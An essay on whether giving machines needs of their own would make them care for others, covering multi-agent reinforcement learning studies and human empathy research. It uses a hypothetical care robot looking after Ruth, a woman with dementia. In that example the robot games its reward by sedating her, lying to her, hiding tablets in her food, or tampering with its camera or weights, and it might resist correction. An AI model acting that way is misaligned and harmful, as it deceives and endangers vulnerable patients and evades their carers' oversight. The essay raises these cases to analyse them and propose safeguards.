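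The weight an agent needs depends on the situation. Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, tested a similar formula in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each agent gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Agents that learned to predict their partners but gave no weight to their partners' points did not cooperate, which agrees with Yoshida and Man's result for cognitive empathy. Pairs that gave the same weight to each other's points cooperated with each other in more than half the rounds once that weight reached about 0.40, which left 0.60 for their own points.

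Yoshida and Man's agents would fall short of this. An agent that gives its partner one third of the weight and itself two thirds scores 3 for cooperating and 3.33 for defecting when it is sure its partner will cooperate. Giving the partner half as much weight as itself is therefore enough to make an agent feed a starving partner, but not to stop it from defecting when it expects the partner to cooperate.

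Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, propose measuring a dilemma by the largest share of its own reward that each agent can keep, while giving the rest to the others, and still prefer to cooperate. Food sharing is an easy dilemma by this measure, because the one-step threshold of w = 0.1 means the possessor could keep about 91 per cent of its reward and still prefer to share.

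Albarracin and colleagues also tested one-sided concern by pairing an agent that gave 60 per cent of the weight to its partner's points with one that gave none. The first agent kept cooperating and lost by 5 points to 0 in every round. Predicting its partner's behaviour did not protect it, because the weight it gave to the partner's points was fixed.

Coupling also has no separate term for fairness. In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) reduced an agent's reward when others were ahead of it, which they compare to envy, and when it was ahead of others, which they compare to guilt. In one of their games, apples grow only if somebody leaves the orchard to clean the water supply, and guilt made agents more willing to do this. In another, apples stop growing back if the agents pick them all. Envy, which few people would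 call a caring motive, protected this shared resource better than guilt did, because envious agents punished those who took too much. A single envious agent in a group of five was enough to improve the outcome.

Later studies varied these preferences further. *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning* (McKee, Gemp and colleagues, 2020) gave members of the same group different degrees of concern for others. Its results suggest that agents trained in these mixed groups cope better with new situations. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) combines concern for others with a preference for fairness.

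*Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) describes the closest parallel to the self-decoder. Each agent learns to predict its own reward from what it sees and does, then uses what it learned to estimate the rewards of other agents it observes. An agent that has earned 10 points by walking through a door can infer that another agent walking through it is earning 10. In one game, five agents can leave a room only if three of them pull a lever at the same time, and each puller loses 1 point. Selfish agents never learned to pull it. Two kinds of agent that estimated each other's rewards reached the best possible total, 17 points, although none of them had an energy level to regulate.

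Mohamed and colleagues also found that a group can do well overall while some of its members do badly. In a version of the apple-and-water game, agents that valued one another's rewards and could see them directly collected the most apples, about 1,530. But the poorest of the five got none, and the two poorest did 96 per cent of the cleaning. Agents that estimated the others' rewards and disliked inequality collected about 12 per cent fewer apples but shared both the fruit and the work almost equally. In another test, two of the five agents valued apples twice as much as the rest. When those two got apples, the others judged how much those apples were worth by how much they valued apples themselves, and no group gave more apples to the agents that valued them more.

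Needs might help prevent very unequal outcomes. If an apple always earns 1 point, it adds the same amount to the group's total no matter who eats it. In the five-square world, a meal is worth more to a hungrier agent and has negative value for a full one, so a coupled agent has a reason to feed the hungrier of two partners and to stop when both are full. But this effect comes from the squared gap in the drive formula. A designer could get it in agents without needs by making each extra apple worth less to whoever eats it.

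A supporter of feeling machines could reply that an agent must have needs of its own to recognize them in others, because the self-decoder learns from the possessor's own energy. But the agents in Mohamed and colleagues' study learned from ordinary rewards to read others, and a designer could also train a decoder on examples of other agents' expressions and energy levels.

Yoshida and Man did not test a possessor that has the coupling term but no needs of its own. By the arithmetic above, it would give up nothing by passing food, so it would pass whenever its partner was Low, at any positive w. A possessor with its own needs and w at 0.5 eats first when both are hungry. In the simulation, the possessor without needs would starve and end the episode, but a robot running on mains electricity could keep passing food indefinitely.

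The coupling formula also does not distinguish concern from personal distress. Yoshida and Man's agents could not stop a partner's drive from counting toward their own, so they could reduce the partner's share of D only by feeding the partner. Suppose the possessor could also turn away, and a partner it couldn't see added nothing to its drive. A Low partner adds 1.50 to D. Turning away would remove all of that, while feeding the partner would remove 1.47, because a High partner still adds a little. The possessor would therefore do slightly better by turning away.

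## Would a machine coupled to people protect them?

A machine coupled to a person has a reason to raise its estimate of how well that person is doing. Helping the person is usually the obvious way to do this, but there are other ways, and they are most dangerous to people who can't easily object. A Science News reporter wrote that Man and Damasio's prediction of ethical robots might seem "a bit optimistic".

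Christov-Moore and colleagues (2025) list eldercare first among the settings that need trustworthy robots. Suppose a robot looks after Ruth, an 84-year-old woman with arthritis and moderate dementia, in her flat. It brings her meals, hands her medicines and can call a doctor. Its total drive is its own drive plus half of Ruth's. Ruth's drive is the square of the gap that the robot's decoder estimates between her condition and her set point. With β at 100, the robot receives a reward of 17.5 when that gap falls from 0.6 to 0.1.

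Ruth and her numbers are invented. Yoshida and Man coupled simulated agents only to one another, so the calculations here apply their formula to a case they did not study. There is also little experience to check these results against. *Ethical governance of AI-based humanoid carebots* reports that we know very little about how humanoid care robots of any kind work out in practice.

### Reading a different body

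Yoshida and Man's agents use their own expressions to interpret a partner's, which requires what they call "some level of physiological similarity". Ruth and the robot have very little. In *Your Robot Will Feel You Now*, Lim and Yalçin (2026) compare a robot's low battery to hunger and its hot motors to a person feeling too hot, but nothing in the robot corresponds to a bladder infection. Even a real similarity can mislead the robot. If its motors tend to overheat, it does best in a cool room, so if it judged Ruth's comfort by its own, it might turn her heating down in January. In *Social drives 1*, a 2025 essay on human social instincts, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes writes that people make the same mistake, often wanting for others what they would like themselves.

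Engineers have tried to use a robot's body to infer what people feel. The robot in *Evolving robot empathy towards humans with motor disabilities through artificial pain generation* projects a person's shoulder movements onto its own arm, which is a sensible approach because the robot also has a shoulder. If the movements lead towards joint positions that it classes as painful, the robot generates a synthetic pain signal and responds to the person.

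For most other complaints, engineers would do better to train the decoder on people. Sampson, Davies and Vickerstaff (2025) tested a pain-assessment app on 63 patients with dementia in *Evaluation of the psychometric properties of PainChek in older general hospital patients*. The app scans the face for nine signs of pain, and a human observer enters up to 33 others, such as resisting care. After patients had moved, the app's scores correlated fairly closely with those of an established observation scale (0.79, where 1 is perfect), but at rest the correlation was only 0.53. The app rated pain as "none" in 86 per cent of the resting assessments, while 40 per cent of patients had pain at rest according to the other scale.

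Part of that difference may come from the scales' different thresholds for pain, since the app counts up to six signs as no pain. Sampson and colleagues consider it valid and reliable, and a nurse who doubts a reading of "none" can look again. The robot would have no such reason to, because that reading makes Ruth's part of its drive zero.

Automatic face reading is harder with people of Ruth's age. *Remembering past emotions* warns that programs can mistake wrinkles for emotions, and *Characteristic Facial Expressions During Visual Fixation in Japanese Older Adults* notes that older faces remain underrepresented. Dementia may also change how people show what they feel. *Emotion expressions and cognitive impairments in the elderly* cites studies in which people with dementia showed more facial signs of pain and fewer positive emotions than others did. A decoder trained on healthy adults might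 therefore misjudge Ruth's pain and pleasure.

Machines can still outperform people at recognising pain from facial expressions. *Facial Expressions as a Nexus for Health Assessment* describes two laboratory studies in which programs told real pain from faked pain with 85 and 88 per cent accuracy. Human observers managed 55 and 49 per cent, about as well as guessing. But these programs learn from human faces, not from the robot's battery or motors, so improving them would make the robot's own needs less relevant to reading Ruth. Christov-Moore and colleagues (2025) argue that machines and people who face similar dangers would find it easier to communicate about risks and needs. That might help a robot understand why falls are bad, but it would not help the robot detect whether Ruth's hip hurts this morning.

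The robot could also ask Ruth. Sampson and colleagues call self-report the gold standard for assessing pain, though many people with dementia find it difficult. Only one of their 63 patients personally consented to take part in the study, and relatives or staff had to agree for the others. Someone who can't decide whether to join a study may still be able to say where it hurts, so asking is worthwhile. But the robot would need another source of information when Ruth can't answer.

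### A calm patient may still be ill

Even if the robot read Ruth more accurately, it could change what it reads without improving her health. Suppose she has a painful bladder infection, and the decoder correctly puts her gap at 0.6.

| What happens | Ruth's real gap afterwards | Gap the decoder reads | Robot's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot calls a doctor, who cures the infection | 0.1 | 0.1 | 17.5 |
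| The robot gives her a sedative | 0.6 | 0 | 18 |
| The robot tells her that her late husband will be home for tea | 0.6 | 0.2 | 16 |
| A visitor arrives and Ruth smiles politely | 0.6 | 0.3 | 13.5 |

The sedative yields slightly more reward than the cure. It also works within the hour, whereas antibiotics take days, and the robot gives more weight to early rewards than to late ones. A robot that planned further ahead might predict that the infection would get worse, but this would lower the sedative's expected reward only if the robot also predicted that the decoder would detect the change.

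This is reward hacking, earning reward in ways the designers did not intend. According to research cited in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), it gets worse as a system tries harder to maximize an imperfect measure of what people want. A more capable robot would therefore probably find more such shortcuts.

Some of them would be hard to notice. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (2025) counts it as reward hacking when an AI system nudges people towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If Ruth gets upset whenever she can't go out to the garden, the robot could take her there, which is slow and risky, or gradually discourage her from wanting to go. Once she stopped asking, the decoder would classify her as content. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026) uses the term "pathogenic vulnerability" for a weakness created or worsened by attempts to help.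 Ruth might develop one if a year indoors left her unable to walk to the garden.

Human carers have bodies like Ruth's and can feel for her, but care homes also use drugs to keep people calm. In *Psychotropic drug use among older Swedish nursing home residents with cognitive impairment*, 20.5 per cent of the residents were taking an antipsychotic. These drugs raise the risk of stroke and death in people with dementia. Yet when Raza, Piekarz and colleagues (2023) reviewed 14 surveys covering 2,059 care-home staff in *A systematic review of quantitative studies exploring staff views on antipsychotic use*, they found that staff mostly viewed the drugs favourably. In one survey described in *Nurses' attitudes, beliefs and knowledge of sleep health in residential aged care*, 57 per cent of nurses said antipsychotics reduced the psychological burden on staff, and 44 per cent said they reduced the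 workload. Most were neutral or disagreed when asked whether the drugs improved residents' quality of life.

Staff have many motives, including protecting other residents from violence, so these figures don't isolate the effect of empathy. But Australian doctors quoted in *Psychotropic medications versus non-pharmacologic approaches for managing behavioural and psychological symptoms* reported emotional pressure to prescribe from staff and families. Many of those relatives presumably cared a good deal about the patient. Being upset by a patient's agitation can make people want it to stop, whether or not that is good for the patient.

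Building on homeostasis, Christov-Moore and colleagues (2025) reply that machines should maximize empowerment, which is roughly how much an agent's actions can influence its future. Ruth can influence very little while sedated, so a robot that valued her empowerment would have a reason to keep her awake and able to walk. They cite a simulation in which an agent gave up some of its own freedom of action so that a "pet" could move about more, although nobody had given the agent the goal of helping.

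On this account, the robot values other people's empowerment because its own future depends on them. Ruth can't repair the robot or pay its electricity bill, so by this reasoning it has a stronger motive to look after the maintenance engineer than to look after her. Its designers could add Ruth's empowerment to the drive directly, but then they would be choosing the robot's values for it, as designers ordinarily do.

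Christov-Moore and colleagues also hope that vulnerable machines would learn to be cautious about anything irreversible. This caution might prevent a fatal overdose, but it might not stop a machine from giving a normal dose of a sedative, which wears off by the evening. It might also discourage a hip replacement that would let Ruth walk again, because the surgery can't be undone.

Ordinary safeguards are more direct and don't require the robot to have needs. The robot could treat Ruth's face as evidence of how she is, without making a calm face the goal. A nurse who visits each week could check her health in ways the robot can't influence, and a locked cabinet could keep the sedatives out of its reach.

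### Looking away

The robot could also lower its drive without doing anything to Ruth. In Yoshida and Man's food-sharing world, an agent that could turn away from a hungry partner would do slightly better by turning away than by feeding it. Byrnes argues that people have a similar incentive, because sympathy with a sufferer is unpleasant. He lists five ways in which they avoid it, and each has a rough equivalent in the robot:

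- **Not paying attention:** the robot points its camera at the wall.
- **Not seeing a person there:** its software stops recognizing the shape under the blanket as Ruth.
- **Seeing an enemy:** the weight on her drive becomes negative, so that her suffering earns reward.
- **Seeing someone unimportant:** the weight shrinks towards zero.
- **Believing that the sufferer is fine:** the decoder drifts towards cheerful readings.

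*An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) describes two kinds of reward tampering that cover most of this list. A system can tamper with the inputs to its reward, such as by covering a camera, or with the reward function itself, such as by changing the weight. If Ruth's gap is 0.6, cutting her weight from 0.5 to 0 earns the robot 18, the same as sedating her. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* reports that researchers have observed reward tampering in language models, though under conditions they set up for the purpose.

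Byrnes suggests a way to discourage looking away. Someone who sees a large spider and shuts their eyes doesn't feel safe, because believing the spider is nearby is also unpleasant. He thinks the brain extends the bad feeling from the sight to the belief. The robot could keep its last estimate of Ruth's condition when it leaves the room, and raise that estimate the longer it goes without checking. The robot would then gain nothing by leaving her at 0.6, and would lose 6.5 if the estimate rose to 0.7. Byrnes took the idea from the study of brains, but engineers could use it in a robot with no needs of its own.

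They would also have to decide what the decoder should report if Ruth died. If it returned zero whenever it found no expression to read, the robot would be rewarded as much for her death as for her complete recovery. Lim and Yalçin similarly worry that a robot that can really feel for others might try to reduce its own pain by eliminating whatever causes it, including the people who came to it for empathy.

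Whether the robot would choose to change the weight depends on how it makes decisions. If it judges each plan by the weight it has now, it would reject setting the weight to zero, because the robot would then neglect Ruth. If it has learned to do whatever raises its reward number, it would favor changing the weight. Alignment researchers would therefore prefer the first design, though it might also resist engineers who wanted to correct a badly chosen weight. With either design, the manufacturer could use ordinary computer security, such as keeping the weight and the decoder on a separate computer that the robot can't alter and setting an alarm to go off if something blocks the camera.

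A system that is unaffected by someone else's distress has less reason to avoid it. Tests described in *In praise of empathic AI* (2024) suggest that ChatGPT does not avoid expressing empathy for strangers, whereas people tend to, and does not grow reluctant over time as people do. The tests measured words, not physical care such as helping someone to the bathroom. But they suggest that coupling a care robot to a person's distress could give it a motive for neglect that it would not otherwise have.

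### Wishes that have no set point

Some treatments are painful at first but help later. Exercises after a fall might raise Ruth's gap for half an hour a day but lower it for years afterwards, and a coupled robot that planned far enough ahead would encourage her to do them. It would have more trouble if she accepted pain for something the formula doesn't include.

Ruth's painkillers make her drowsy. Her grandson is visiting on Sunday, and she wants to skip that morning's dose so she can talk to him. Without the tablet, her gap rises from 0.2 to 0.5, which lowers the robot's reward by 10.5. The robot gets the 10.5 back when she takes her evening dose, but discounting makes the later gain worth less, so it still loses reward over the day. Unless the decoder picks up her pleasure in the visit, the robot has no reason to accept her choice, and it could get more reward by hiding the tablet in her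 yoghurt. Byrnes gives a similar example, in which sympathy pushes people to slip antidepressants into an unhappy person's drink. He thinks the wish for other people's approval usually stops them.

A designer could add truth and autonomy as further needs, each with its own set point. But the usual formula penalizes going above a set point as well as falling below it. If the set point for honesty were 90 per cent, the robot would lose reward for always telling Ruth the truth. If it were 100 per cent, the robot would still trade honesty for comfort. Suppose the lie about her husband left honesty 0.2 below its set point, and honesty had the same weight as her other needs. The robot would lie, because it would lose 2 units of reward for lying and gain 16 because she was calmer.

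A rule can prevent such trades, for example by forbidding the robot to give medicine secretly, however much pain this would relieve. Anderson and Anderson (2019) defend this approach in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents*. They want robots to follow ethical principles and recognize human feelings, but not to have emotions, because they think a principle is more reliable than "the whims of emotion". Their proposal comes from machine ethics and does not depend on homeostasis.

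Rules also leave hard cases. Next month Ruth may refuse the same tablet because she thinks it is poison, and someone will have to decide whether to respect her refusal. *Relational Autonomy, Dementia, and AI-Based Care Robots* favours a relational view of autonomy, on which a person's preferences still matter when she can no longer communicate them. Ruth's daughter may know that her mother has always put up with pain to keep a clear head. A robot could record and follow what the daughter says, but it could not work out that preference from Ruth's face.

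### Who comes first

When the robot can't meet both its own needs and Ruth's at once, the weight determines whose needs the robot meets first. Suppose its battery gap is 0.6, and it can either recharge fully or relieve all of Ruth's discomfort. Recharging earns 36. Because her drive counts half as much, relieving her discomfort earns more only if her gap is above about 0.85, so she has to be considerably worse off than the robot before it helps her first.

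Raising the weight to 10 would make the robot put Ruth first at any gap above about 0.19. If it then considered only the next reward, it might answer every small complaint until its battery ran out, and be unable to help when she fell. A robot that planned ahead would recharge while she slept. Looking after itself would then benefit Ruth, but a timer could also make it recharge at night.

With several patients, the shape of the drive formula also matters. Suppose the robot now works in a care home, where one resident has a gap of 0.5 and two others, in another room, have gaps of 0.3 each. All three have the same weight, and the robot can visit only one room. Squaring the gaps gives 0.25 for the first resident and 0.18 for the other two together, so the robot goes to the first. Without squaring, the totals would be 0.5 and 0.6, and the robot would go to the other two. The squared formula comes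 from models of an animal's own needs, and here it would determine which residents had to wait.

The residents' behaviour would also affect the result. Byrnes points out that anyone who cares about another person's feelings can be manipulated by the feelings that person displays. A resident who learned that groaning brought the robot could get more of its time, leaving less for a stoical neighbour. People outside the coupling would do worse still. If the night porter had no weight in it, the robot could wake him ten times to fetch Ruth another blanket without being affected by his exhaustion.

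Homeostasis does not determine what the weights should be. An animal's set points come largely from evolution, which tied them to keeping one body alive, so they offer no guide to weighing three residents and a porter against one another. The care home could weight everyone equally, or give more weight to residents whose families paid more. Hospitals face similar choices when they decide which patients to treat first, and patients can at least dispute triage rules that are written down. Residents could dispute a robot's weights too, if the manufacturer told them what the weights were.

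## Do people care because they are vulnerable themselves?

The case for feeling machines relies partly on the idea that people care about others' suffering because they can suffer themselves. It seems natural that a nurse who remembers how much her own broken hip hurt would be gentler with a patient who has just broken his. But the idea could mean either that vulnerability is necessary for care, so that only someone who can suffer is able to care about suffering, or that it is sufficient, so that anyone who can suffer will come to care. Christov-Moore and colleagues (2023) relied on something like the first claim when they called vulnerable AI necessary. Anyone who expects a robot to become kind once it has needs is relying on the second.

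Nobody can directly test whether people care about others because they are vulnerable themselves, since there are no invulnerable people to compare them with. Researchers have instead dulled people's pain for an hour or two, and studied people who have never felt pain.

### Seeing pain and feeling it

The neuroscientist Tania Singer and her colleagues ran the best-known brain-imaging study, *Empathy for pain involves the affective but not sensory components of pain* (2004), with 16 couples. Each woman lay in a scanner while her partner sat beside it, and a signal showed her which of them was getting a painful shock. Two regions, the anterior insula and part of the anterior cingulate cortex, responded both to her own pain and to the signal that her partner was in pain. They responded more strongly in women who scored higher on empathy. Other regions, which process the physical sensation of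 pain, responded only to her own pain. Singer and her colleagues concluded that people share the unpleasantness of another's pain but not the sensation.

Two responses in the same brain region may be different responses. Rütgen, Seidel and colleagues (2015), in *Placebo analgesia and its opioidergic regulation*, point out that both regions also respond to anything that stands out, and that a scanner averages over thousands of neurons. *Evidence for mirror systems in emotions* cites more precise evidence from single neurons in the cingulate cortex, which were active both when a person felt pain and when they saw someone else in pain.

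Even a truly shared response might have little to do with caring. *Neural Mechanisms With Respect to Different Paradigms and Relevant Regulatory Factors in Empathy for Pain* notes that seeing someone in pain may also keep the observer alert to danger. If a cook is about to pick up a pan and sees a colleague burn his hand on it, she has reason to wince even if she dislikes him.

### Dulling the observer's own pain

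If people use their own pain system to respond to other people's pain, a painkiller should weaken that response as well as their own pain. Rütgen and colleagues tested this by giving 49 people a pill with no active ingredient and telling them it was a powerful painkiller. They compared this group with 53 people who had no such treatment. Everyone received shocks and also watched another person receive them. Although the researchers explained that the pill did nothing for the other person, those who took it rated both their own pain and the other person's as milder, and found watching less unpleasant.

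Researchers usually report the size of such differences as Cohen's d, the gap between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of scores. If d is 0.5, a random member of the higher-scoring group will outscore a random member of the other group about 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the groups did not differ. In this experiment, d was 0.79 for the participants' own pain, 0.52 for their judgment of the other person's pain and 0.44 for their distress at watching it.

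When people believe they have taken a painkiller, their bodies can release their own opioids. In a second experiment, Rütgen and colleagues gave 50 people the fake painkiller and also gave half of them naltrexone, which blocks opioids. The naltrexone group rated their own pain and the other person's pain about as highly as people who had never taken the fake painkiller. This is better evidence than a brain scan alone, because the researchers blocked opioids and observed a change in the ratings.

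People may also have judged the other person's experience by their own. Someone who finds the bathwater lukewarm will expect others to find it lukewarm too, however much she cares about them. Judging this way would explain the lower ratings of the other person's pain, and perhaps the lower distress, because people have less reason to be upset by a shock they think is mild.

Hartmann, Forbes and colleagues (2022), in *Placebo Analgesia Reduces Costly Prosocial Helping to Lower Another Person’s Pain*, went on to measure helping. They preregistered the study, meaning they published their plan before collecting data, and compared 45 people who had taken a fake painkiller with 45 who hadn't. In each of 75 rounds, a participant could rest, and another person would then get six shocks. Or the participant could squeeze a handle, at between 30 and 70 per cent of full strength, to spare that person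 between one and five of them. (The other person was working with the researchers and got no shocks.)

The people who had taken the pill helped less often only when a squeeze would spare the other person a single shock. When it would spare five, the two groups helped almost equally often. The pill group also squeezed very slightly less hard. The pill clearly reduced the participants' own pain, but this time it made no significant difference to their empathy. So people with dulled pain still helped when their help mattered most, and a general loss of empathy doesn't easily explain the small change in their behaviour. An exploratory analysis did suggest that participants whose own pain fell most were less distressed by the other person's pain and helped less.

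All these experiments come from one laboratory at the University of Vienna. Its researchers also tested a fake painkilling gel, which people believe numbs only one part of the body, and found that it did not reduce empathy (Hartmann, Riva and colleagues, 2021, *Placebo Analgesia Does Not Reduce Empathy for Naturalistic Depictions of Others’ Pain*). But a group in Beijing, which selected people who responded well to placebos, reported that a placebo weakened the posterior insula's response to pictures of pain (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2020, *Placebo Effect on Modulating Empathic Pain*). That result is hard to reconcile with Singer's study of couples, in which the same region responded only to a woman's own pain.

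In the newest Vienna experiment, *Shared effects of the opioid antagonist naltrexone on first-hand and empathic pain*, Braunstein, Rütgen and Lamm (2026) gave 35 people naltrexone in one session and a placebo in another. They told the participants that both were contrast agents for the scanner, so that they would not expect any change in pain. Naltrexone reduced the participants' own pain from the shocks and their distress at the other person's pain. It had no significant effect on how much pain they thought the other person was in, or on how long they could keep a hand in cold water. Blocking the body's opioids ought to make pain worse, and the researchers can't explain why it reduced pain here. Both effects went in the same unexpected direction, which counts somewhat in favour of a shared mechanism, but the sample was small and a technical fault ruined the brain scans.

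In two double-blind experiments in 2016, psychologists at Ohio State University gave students either 1,000 mg of the painkiller paracetamol or a placebo, then asked about people who had, for example, caught their fingers in a door or lost their father. Students who had taken paracetamol reported less distress and, in the second experiment, less concern. They also found blasts of noise less unpleasant, which accounted for why they reacted less to someone else hearing the same noise, but not why they reacted less to the other misfortunes. Mischkowski, Crocker and Way later found in *A Social Analgesic?* (2019) that paracetamol also reduces people's pleasure at others' good fortune, so it may simply dull feelings in general.

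A recent study using pictures of injured hands and feet mostly failed to find the effect. *The Effect of Acetaminophen on Cognitive and Emotional Pain Empathy* (Vojcek, Robbins and colleagues, 2025), a conference abstract, reports slightly lower average scores after paracetamol but no significant difference overall. Only men rated the pain in the pictures lower, a pattern the researchers found when they later added sex to the analysis.

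| Study | Treatment | People | Own pain | Distress at another's pain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rütgen and colleagues, first experiment | Fake painkiller | 102 | Lower (d = 0.79) | Lower (0.44) |
| Ohio State experiments | Paracetamol | 194 | Lower for loud noise (about 0.5) | Lower (0.47) |
| Hartmann and colleagues (2022) | Fake painkiller | 90 | Lower | No significant difference (0.15 at most) |
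| Vojcek and colleagues | Paracetamol | 127 | Not reported | No significant difference |
| Braunstein and colleagues | Naltrexone | 35 | Lower (0.43) | Lower (0.36) |

If painkillers made people noticeably less caring, we might expect to see it in those who take them often. *A pill as a quick solution* (Banwinkler, Rütgen and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 940 people, mostly young adults in Austria and Germany, and found almost no correlation between how often they took painkillers and how empathetic or helpful they said they were. People who took a pill at the first sign of pain described themselves as slightly less concerned for others and less helpful (correlations of −0.12 and −0.16), but personality could explain this. Most of the sample took painkillers less than once a week, so the survey could have missed an effect in heavy users.

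### People who have never felt pain

A few people are born unable to feel pain. They can lean on a hot stove without noticing, and many injure themselves badly as children. If caring about other people's pain required having felt pain, these people should be indifferent to it.

For *Is pain the price of empathy?* (2006), the neurologist Nicolas Danziger and his colleagues tested patients born unable to feel pain. The patients rated the pain in written descriptions of painful situations much as other people did, and they were about as likely to see pain in a face. But when they watched videos of accidents without seeing or hearing the victim's reaction, they gave lower and more variable ratings and were less upset than other people. Patients who scored high on emotional empathy tended to give these videos higher ratings.

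In 2009, Danziger's team scanned such patients while they watched others in pain. *Walking a fine line* reports that the anterior insula and the mid-cingulate cortex responded in the patients too, even though these regions were thought to match another person's pain to one's own. Greater empathy was also associated with more activity in regions people use to take someone else's perspective, but only in the patients. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, suggests that the patients may compensate by working out from the situation what others would simply feel.

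People often empathize with pain they cannot feel themselves. Commenting on the study reported in Science News' *I feel your pain, even though I can't feel mine*, pain researcher Marco Loggia asked how a man can understand menstrual pain, or how anyone can feel for a dog that has hurt its tail. *Pain suffering and the self. An active allostatic inference explanation* describes people born without a limb who feel distress when they see pictures of injuries to that limb.

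Paul, a man with congenital insensitivity to pain, says in Macmillan's *The Stuff of Superheroes* that he has "a hard time showing empathy to someone who is in pain". As a boy, he broke his own fingers because his parents wouldn't give him a snack. Danziger's results suggest that empathy varies widely among people with the condition and that Paul is at the low end.

Patients who have never felt pain can still care about other people's pain, though they may underestimate it when nobody cries out. This doesn't show that a being with no needs could care, because the patients still get hungry and frightened, and they can lose people they love. Those experiences give them some idea of what it is like for things to go badly. A machine with no needs wouldn't have even that, so no human patient is a good guide to whether it could care.

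### People who can be hurt but do not mind hurting others

People with psychopathy, to whom some critics compare today's AI, have bodies as vulnerable as anyone else's. They need food and can be injured. Yet *The anatomy of empathy* describes the disorder as a mixture of callousness, shallow emotions, lack of guilt, antisocial behaviour and impulsiveness. This suggests that having a vulnerable body is not sufficient to make a person care about others.

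In 1997, the psychologist James Blair and his colleagues measured how much 18 men with psychopathy and 18 other men sweated while looking at pictures. The two groups reacted similarly to threatening pictures, but the men with psychopathy reacted less to pictures of people in distress. In 2013, Abigail Marsh and her colleagues asked 14 adolescents with psychopathic traits and 21 others to imagine painful injuries. As the injuries became more painful, several brain regions linked to empathy responded less in the adolescents with psychopathic traits than in the others. In the amygdala, the difference was clearest when they imagined the injury happening to someone else.

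But psychopathy also gives some support to the idea that people use their own feelings to understand others'. Marsh has argued that people with psychopathy feel unusually little fear, and that fear is the expression they have most trouble recognizing in others. If this is right, they may be missing one kind of vulnerability. A supporter of feeling machines could then argue that a machine needs fear, and not only a battery that can run flat.

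Harma Meffert and her colleagues found in 2013 that the deficit depends partly on whether people are trying to imagine what someone else feels. They scanned 18 offenders with psychopathy and 26 other men while they watched clips of one hand hurting or caressing another. According to *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals*, when the offenders simply watched, their brain activity showed little of the usual overlap with their activity when they felt pain themselves. When the researchers asked them to imagine what the person in the clip was feeling, the overlap was similar to that of the other men.

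*Capacity for upregulation of emotional processing in psychopathy* points out that participants in much of the earlier research only looked at pictures, so the results show that people with psychopathy don't respond normally, but not that they are unable to. They may pay less attention to other people's emotions, or have less motivation to respond. But instructions don't always help. In an experiment described in *The Empathic Brain of Psychopaths*, participants had to imagine a painful injury happening to another person. The higher they scored on the emotional and interpersonal traits of psychopathy, the less the amygdala and insula responded.

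If someone shares other people's pain only when asked to, that ability will not protect a stranger they meet on a dark street. Similarly, a robot's ability to share a patient's pain would not protect the patient if the robot used it only when a nurse told it to.

### Unfair players and rival fans

Most people have empathy, but not for everybody. In a 2006 experiment by Singer and her colleagues, 16 men and 16 women played a game for money with two actors, one who played fairly and one who didn't. The participants then watched both get painful shocks. When the fair player was in pain, both men and women showed the usual responses in the insula and cingulate cortex. When the unfair player was in pain, the men's responses were much weaker. In the men, regions linked to reward became more active instead, and more so in those who said they wanted revenge.

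In a 2010 study by Grit Hein and her colleagues, 16 male football fans watched a fan of their own team or of a rival team get a painful shock, and could then choose to take half of the other man's pain themselves. They did this more often for fans of their own team. The response in a participant's insula to a fellow fan's pain predicted how often he would help. When a rival was in pain, activity in a brain region linked to reward predicted that the participant would not help.

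Both samples were small, and later work has found that such effects vary with the situation, but the general point has other support. *What Are You Feeling?* (Lamm, Nusbaum and colleagues, 2007) describes empathy for pain as strongly dependent on the people involved and the circumstances. *The Role of Sensorimotor Processes in Pain Empathy* cites an experiment in which watching an actor in pain made people's own pain feel worse, and more so if they liked him. The rival fan's hand was as easy to hurt as the fellow fan's, and the observers were no less vulnerable from one shock to the next, so vulnerability can't explain why their response changed.

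### Does suffering make people kinder?

In 2016, Daniel Lim and David DeSteno found some evidence that people who have suffered more care more about others. People who reported more severe past adversity tended to be more empathetic and compassionate, and this compassion was associated with giving more to others. In *It's probably like a web*, a set of interviews with bisexual women and others who had chronic pain, all the participants said their pain had made them more empathetic. One said she could see her own struggles in other people.

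These are mostly people's descriptions of themselves, and few people would tell an interviewer that their troubles had made them unkind. *Chronic Pain Modulates Empathic Responses in People with Spinal Cord Injury* cites studies in which people with chronic pain had weaker responses in the brain networks for empathy. This may be because people in pain have little attention to spare for the pain of others.

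Rachel Ruttan and her colleagues showed in 2015 that having been through an ordeal can make people harsher towards others who struggle with it. In one experiment, people taking part in a charity plunge into an icy lake read about a man who lost his nerve and backed out. Those who had already plunged had less compassion for him than those still waiting. In another, people who had been bullied at school were harder than others on a bullied teenager who had lashed out, but not on one who was coping. Ruttan and her colleagues suggest that people forget how bad an ordeal was but remember that they got through it, so they judge anyone who doesn't.

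A robot might well make the same mistake. Suppose it has learned to get through a low battery by switching off everything it doesn't need and waiting. If it judged a hungry patient by its own history, it could conclude that she should lie still until her next meal.

### Helping and escaping

People who share someone's distress may still not help, because they can leave instead. The psychologist Daniel Batson spent much of his career trying to separate concern from personal distress by giving people an easy way to leave. In a 1981 experiment, 44 women watched a student called Elaine, really an actress, who seemed to be getting electric shocks. Elaine said she had fallen onto an electric fence as a child, so even mild shocks were very unpleasant for her. The experimenter then asked each participant if she would take Elaine's place.

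Batson and his colleagues told half the women that they would have to watch all ten rounds of shocks if they didn't swap places with Elaine, and told the others that they could leave after two. Each woman also read a questionnaire that Elaine had supposedly filled in, which showed values and interests either much like the woman's own or quite different. The researchers expected the women to feel more concern for Elaine if she seemed similar to them.

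| | Elaine seemed different | Elaine seemed similar |
|---|---|---|
| Hard to leave | 64% took her place | 82% took her place |
| Easy to leave | 18% took her place | 91% took her place |

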